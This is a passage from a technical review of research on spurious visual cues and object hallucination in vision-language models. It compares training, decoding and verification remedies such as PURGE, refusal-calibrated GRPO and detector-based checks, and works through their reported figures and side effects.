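| Training questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: original questions, new cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B: original questions, new cues | Llama 3.2 11B: ordinary questions |
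|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic pictures with the cue | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on the synthetic pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on new cues, to 78.4%. Training on ordinary questions didn't help Qwen, so practice with the question format doesn't explain its gain. But training on the synthetic pictures also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, by 14 points for Qwen and nearly 17 for Llama.

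Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that they did worse on ordinary questions because they had been relying on shortcuts there. But the models may instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to reject the answer that the most obvious cue points to. This rule works on the synthetic training pictures because the most obvious cue in every one of them points to a wrong answer. It would also work on new misleading cues, but it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious cue usually points to the right answer. Testing the trained models on pictures in which the cue points to the right answer would help to separate the two explanations.

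Prompting also did better here than in SpurLens. When the researchers told the models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them, GPT-4o's score on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and Qwen's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Scores on ordinary questions changed by 2 points or less. Some of GPT-4o's gain probably comes from selection, because the set consists of questions it got wrong with the plain prompt, and almost any change of wording would correct some of them.

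### Shortcuts that give right answers

A search that starts from errors can miss a shortcut that usually works. In the earlier set of 100 photographs, the hand rule made only 10 errors, and it would have made none if the set had contained no balls far from a player. SpurLens can find cues among right answers because it compares recognition rates with and without the cue, but it also needs pictures in which the cue is missing.

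The SpuriVerse method also depends on a proposer. GPT-4o had to explain its own errors, and its prompt stated that each error was most likely due to a spurious correlation. The annotators could correct a bad explanation, but they reviewed only the 1,717 errors that passed this step. If GPT-4o couldn't describe a cue, that cue probably never reached them.

### Searching without a list of suspects

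Two papers from 2026 avoid asking a language model to guess. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search the internal features of image models. They train a second network to reproduce a model's internal calculations using features of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as wheels or windows. They measure the connection between two features as

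connection strength = share of cases in which both are active × weight between them

They look for possible shortcuts by comparing the strength of each connection with how often its two features are active together.

To test whether the connections matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most strongly connected features for each of 50 ImageNet classes with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features did not lower it. The features therefore affect the answer, but they aren't necessarily spurious. Wheels, for example, are a legitimate cue for recognizing a school bus. A person still has to look at the pictures that activate a feature, work out what it represents and decide whether the model should be using it.

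*SPELUNKA* uses captions instead. It was designed for image search with models such as CLIP. One model captions every picture, and another extracts the objects, settings and descriptions from the captions. SPELUNKA then calculates, for each of these items,

shift = share of top-ranked pictures with the item − share of all pictures with the item

One image model ranked pictures of smiling people and of Asian women and men disproportionately high for the query "person". When the researchers repeated the test on a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 shifts were in the same direction as before, although some were tiny.

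The captions contain mistakes, but SPELUNKA includes a proof that these do not reverse a shift on average. If the captioner mentions an item in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then

expected observed shift = (α − β) × true shift

Suppose that scoreboards appear in 60% of the top-ranked pictures and 20% of all pictures, and that the captioner mentions half of them and invents one in 5% of the pictures without one. The observed shift is then (0.50 − 0.05) × 40 = 18 points, which is in the right direction but smaller than the true shift of 40 points. The proof assumes that α and β are the same in the top-ranked pictures as in the rest. A captioner that invents balls mainly in action scenes would break this assumption and could produce a shift where none exists.

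A similar search might find unsuspected cues for the ball. An experimenter could collect sports photographs that people have confirmed contain no ball, and rank them by the probability a vision-language model gives to "yes" when asked whether a ball is visible. Anything unusually common among the highest-ranked photographs is a candidate cue for false reports. People could write the captions used to identify these cues, so that they cover raised arms and camera angles as well as objects. The experimenter could then edit each candidate out of a new set of photographs to test whether the model relies on it.

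## What reduces reliance on context, and at what cost?

A model can keep using a misleading cue after researchers have identified it. Fine-tuning on SpuriVerse's misleading pictures lowered scores on ordinary questions, and SpurLens found that warnings in the prompt helped little. Other researchers have changed the training examples, rewarded refusals, altered how the model generates its answer, or checked the answer with a separate detector. These remedies reduce false reports of absent objects, but several also make the model miss objects that are there.

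### Separating the cue from the answer

One remedy is to train the model on photographs that contain either the object or its usual surroundings, but not both. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method of this kind called PURGE. One version takes a cue found with the SpurLens procedure, such as water for boats, and trains on two kinds of COCO photograph:

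- When a boat appears without water, training raises the probability of "yes" to "Is there a boat in the image?"
- When water appears without a boat, training lowers the probability of "yes".

For the photographs without a boat, the most successful form of training minimises

penalty = (2/β) × ln(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of "yes" before and after training, and β is 0.1. The pull on ln p_new starts at 1 and weakens to 0.67 once p_new is a thousandth of p_old. A simpler method keeps pulling at full strength, which can damage the model's other abilities.

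A second version of PURGE hides either the object or its background. A third removes objects by inpainting and sorts the examples by whether the model answered correctly. Each version used about 16,000 training examples. On pictures with the usual surroundings but no object, the rate of false reports fell from 56–65% to 12–23%.

This looks like a large drop in reliance on context, but the paper also gives accuracy for all four combinations of object and cue. From these figures we can calculate the target and context effects defined earlier, in percentage points, for the version that uses SpurLens cues:

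| | Target effect, before | Target effect, after | Context effect, before | Context effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −5.5 | 44.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.5 | 52.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.0 | 36.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Training made the answers depend much more on the object but hardly changed the effect of the cue. The photographs came from the same COCO split as the training examples, so the method should perform at its best on them.

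The "before" figures are also suspicious. They imply that LLaVA-1.6-7B answered "yes" slightly more often when the object was missing, whereas in the SpurLens tests it answered "yes" far more often when the object was present. The PURGE researchers' POPE scores also imply that untrained LLaVA falsely reported 20% of randomly chosen absent objects but none of the absent objects that POPE selects because they often appear with objects in the picture, which should be the hardest. A fault in how the researchers ran or scored the untrained models would explain both results and make PURGE's gains look larger than they are.

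To measure how often training introduced errors, the researchers compared LLaVA's answers to the same questions before and after it. Between 0.3% and 0.75% of answers went from right to wrong, mainly where the object was small, distant or partly hidden. The researchers don't give an error rate for such objects, and the model got the examples they show wrong both times.

These experiments mostly do not cover balls. For one variant, the researchers used inpainting to remove only objects that filled 1.5% to 20% of the picture, while a ball in a broadcast frame fills less than 0.1%. In the version sorted by the model's answers, an independent detector still detected the object in about 20% of the edited pictures, although the researchers found no failures in a hand check of a tenth of the data. If the detector was right, some of the training taught the model to answer that visible objects were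 absent.

### Rewarding a refusal

A model asked for an object's coordinates also needs to learn to give none when the object is absent. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B would draw a box around a described object or answer "There are none." When nothing in the picture matched the description, the model refused only 5.3% of the time.

They trained it with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each question, and the usual GRPO formula scores each answer against the others:

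advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the object is absent and all eight answers are boxes, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The researchers therefore make one of the eight answers a refusal. The refusal gets a reward of 1 and the seven boxes get 0, so the average is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the refusal's advantage is about 2.6. The researchers halve the advantages for absent objects because refusing is easier to learn than drawing a good box.

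The other safeguard is in the rewards. When the object is present, a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 earns 1, a worse box earns 0 and a refusal costs 1. When it is absent, a refusal earns 1 and a box earns 0. Let p be the probability that the object is visible, and q the probability that the model's box is good if it is. The expected rewards are

box: pq

refusal: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Drawing a box has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is greater than 1 / (2 + q). For a model that draws a good box half the time, the threshold is 40%. Without the penalty for refusing a visible object, it would be 67%. The penalty therefore encourages the model to try when it is only moderately sure that it has found a half-hidden ball. Halving the advantages for absent objects encourages this further.

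| Training | Present objects located | Absent objects refused | Overall, three present per absent | Overall, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% | 39% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 63% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 68% |
| Refusal-calibrated GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 65% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused almost every request for an absent object but located fewer than a third of the present ones. The new method lowered localisation by only 4 points. The overall score depends on the test's ratio of three present objects to one absent, though Yang, Ling and colleagues say that a higher score makes a model strictly better. Ordinary GRPO does better in the last column, which is calculated from their results. Their method does better than GRPO only when more than about 60% of the requests are for present objects.

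The trade-off may be less severe for newer models. Before the same training, Qwen3-VL-4B refused to locate 58.3% of absent objects, and afterwards it refused 71.3%. Localisation also seems to have risen slightly, from about 65% to 67%, judging by the overall scores.

The researchers also tested the models on gRefCOCO, which they had not used for training. The fine-tuned model's refusal rate dropped from 95.4% to 12.8%, so it had probably learned to recognise the training set's altered descriptions and edited pictures. Refusal-calibrated Qwen2.5-VL-7B still refused 62% to 72% of requests for absent objects on gRefCOCO. The paper doesn't show how much of the loss in localisation came from refusals and how much from badly placed boxes, or report results by object size.

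Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PostAlign*, used a simpler signal. Their model normally writes a special token that triggers a box and an outline of the object, and they added a second token that means the object is absent. On questions with a false premise, such as what breed the dog is in a picture without a dog, this raised accuracy from 9.9% to 33.2%, which still left two thirds of the answers wrong. Accuracy on visually difficult questions also rose, from 33.9% to 38.3%. The researchers don't report how often the model rejected objects that were there.

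### Changing how the model writes its answer

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, steer the choice of each word. An object detector first estimates the probability that each kind of object is in the picture. A fine-tuned copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B receives these estimates along with the picture, while the original model receives only the picture. For each possible next word, the program calculates

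combined score = (1 + α) × fine-tuned model's score − α × original model's score

Suppose the original model gives "fork" a score of 2 and the fine-tuned model, whose detector found no fork, gives it 1. With α = 1.5, the researchers' setting for captions, the combined score is 2.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −0.5. The subtraction exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning and the detector's estimates.

The formula follows from the assumption that the fine-tuned model's predictions are a mixture of an ideal model's and the original model's, with the ideal model's share equal to 1 / (1 + α). This implies a share of 40% for captions and 91% for yes-or-no questions, for which the researchers set α to 0.1. It is therefore safer to treat α as a setting chosen to suit the task than as a measure of how close the model is to ideal.

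The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 29.6% to 5.3%. The fine-tuned model alone lowered it to 10.8%, and the subtraction without the detector's estimates lowered it to 18.1%, so both parts helped. But Tan and colleagues don't report how many real objects the captions still mentioned. Many of their example captions are shorter than the original model's, and a shorter caption has fewer chances to mention an absent object.

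The gain was much smaller on POPE's hardest yes-or-no questions. The published scores imply that false reports fell from 31% to 28%, while the share of present objects found fell from 88.8% to 87.5%. Putting the detector's results in the prompt gave a higher F1 score on these questions (85.8% versus 81.2%), but it was less reliable for captions and more sensitive to the detector's errors. Running two models also cut the speed on one graphics processor from 24 tokens per second to 10.

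Tan and colleagues also looked inside LLaVA for the source of a false report. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict which objects the model's description would mention from its internal state at each token. One photograph showed a skateboarder and no benches, but the probe gave "bench" a high probability at some image tokens, and LLaVA went on to describe two benches.

LLaVA processes the image tokens before the question and its own answer, so its earlier words could not have produced the bench signal. This fits poorly with the paper's main explanation, in which words the model has already written cause its errors about the picture. However, this is a single example, and the probe learned what LLaVA tends to mention, which may differ from what it detects. If LLaVA often mentions benches when describing skateboarders, a skateboard alone could produce the signal. The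 probe also used the language model's layers, so the error may not have started in the vision encoder.

### Checking the answer with a separate detector

Another approach leaves the model alone and checks its claims afterwards. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ask the detector OWL-ViT about each object in four ways, such as "sports ball" and "a photo of sports ball". They then calculate

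support = average of the four best detection scores

agreement = share of wordings whose boxes overlap × average IoU of those boxes × average lead over the runner-up

final score = √(support × agreement)

Suppose the average detection score is 0.27 and the average lead, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, is 0.7. If all four boxes overlap with an average IoU of 0.9, agreement is 0.63 and the final score is 0.41. If the boxes are in four different places, the share is 1/4 and the method also sets the IoU term to 1/4, so agreement is 0.04 and the final score is 0.11.

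For captions, the program deletes claims with low scores. In one example, LLaVA's description of a baseball game included a player preparing to catch a ball, but no ball was visible. The program removed the mention of the ball and kept the players, bat and gloves. Across 500 pictures, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of claims at random lowered it only to 43.4%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right claims.

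The program removed 464 claims, of which 373 were clearly false and 38 were ambiguous, so at least 53 of the deleted claims must have been correct. Ren and colleagues report that the edited captions mentioned 75.7% of the real objects but give no figure for the original captions, so we can't calculate how much coverage was lost.

For yes-or-no questions, the method subtracts a threshold from the final score, scales the difference, and adds it to the model's preference for "yes". The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that, on one difficult set of questions, this cut the share of absent objects that LLaVA reported as present from 37% to 17%, but also cut the share of present objects it found from 92% to 81%. At these rates, the method would lower accuracy on any set where more than about 64% of the questions concern objects that are present. A stronger correction reduced the share of present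 objects found to 72%.

Ren and colleagues name small and partly hidden objects as a weakness. OWLv2, a newer version of their detector, missed about half of the parts present in MissingBench-Verified's original photographs. Agreement between the four wordings is also weaker evidence than agreement between four detectors. If OWL-ViT mistakes a white shoe for a "sports ball", it will probably make the same mistake with "a photo of sports ball". The check adds 16% to the running time.

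### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning may help a model infer a ball's position from the players, but it can't restore pixels that never reached the language model. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse overall on five tests of perception. They had also been through extra training, so the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors.

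Liu and colleagues tested reasoning length more directly by adjusting a model's internal state so that it wrote more or less before answering. Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer, peaking at shorter lengths for perception than for mathematics. Leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy. Attention to the image declined in longer answers, and the researchers suggest that this caused the drop in accuracy. The attention result is weak evidence for that explanation, because attention often doesn't show what a model uses, and a longer answer adds text tokens that compete for attention.

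The PostAlign experiments suggest that the best amount of reasoning depends on how hard the question is. Wu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model to mark the object that answered each question. When the model always reasoned first, its average IoU fell from 67.7% to 64.3% on easy questions but rose from 47.0% to 53.9% on hard ones. When it could decide whether to reason, it scored 68.9% on easy questions and 57.2% on hard ones.

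*HumanSightBench* (2026) tested newer models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy and showed that they still have consistent weaknesses in basic perception. Longer reasoning may not fix such errors, since GPT-5.2 did no better at noticing the missing parts in MissingBench-Verified when it reasoned for longer.

### Which costs did the studies measure?

A remedy can make a model refuse to answer when the ball is present but small or half-hidden, ignore context that would have helped, or treat traces of editing as a sign that the ball is gone. None of the studies measured all three side effects.

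| | Missing a present object | Losing useful context | Learning the edits as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURGE | Partly: new errors, but no rates by size | Partly: accuracy with object and cue together | No direct test |
| Refusal-calibrated GRPO | Partly: localisation, but not by size | No | Partly: tests on other collections |
| PostAlign | No | No | No |
| Causal decoding | Partly: yes-or-no questions only | No | No |
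| Agreement verification | Partly: yes-or-no questions, but not by size | No | Not applicable: no training |

In PURGE, LLaVA's accuracy on pictures with both object and cue rose from 60% to 83%. This is reassuring, but context matters most when the object is hard to make out, and PURGE did not test that case separately.

A model that ignores context can lose accuracy when the ball is hard to see. In the earlier soccer example, the ball is at a player's foot in 90% of photographs. If blurred pixels favour the right place by only 5 to 1, a model that ignores the players is right 83% of the time, while one that combines both kinds of evidence correctly is right 90% of the time. An experimenter could measure this loss by blurring the ball by increasing amounts and comparing the model's accuracy before and after it is trained to rely less on context, with the players in view and with them removed.

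Training on edited pictures carries an additional risk. If every picture without a ball has been inpainted, a model can do well in training by learning that a smudge means no ball. The PURGE version based on SpurLens cues avoids this by using unedited photographs. The version that hides objects also reduced false reports on unedited photographs, from 56.0% to 14.9%, so it can't have learned only to recognise edits.

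A direct test would use two kinds of picture that the model had not trained on: unedited photographs without a ball, and edited photographs with the ball put back. A model that had learned to recognise edits would report a ball in the unedited photographs and no ball in the edited ones.
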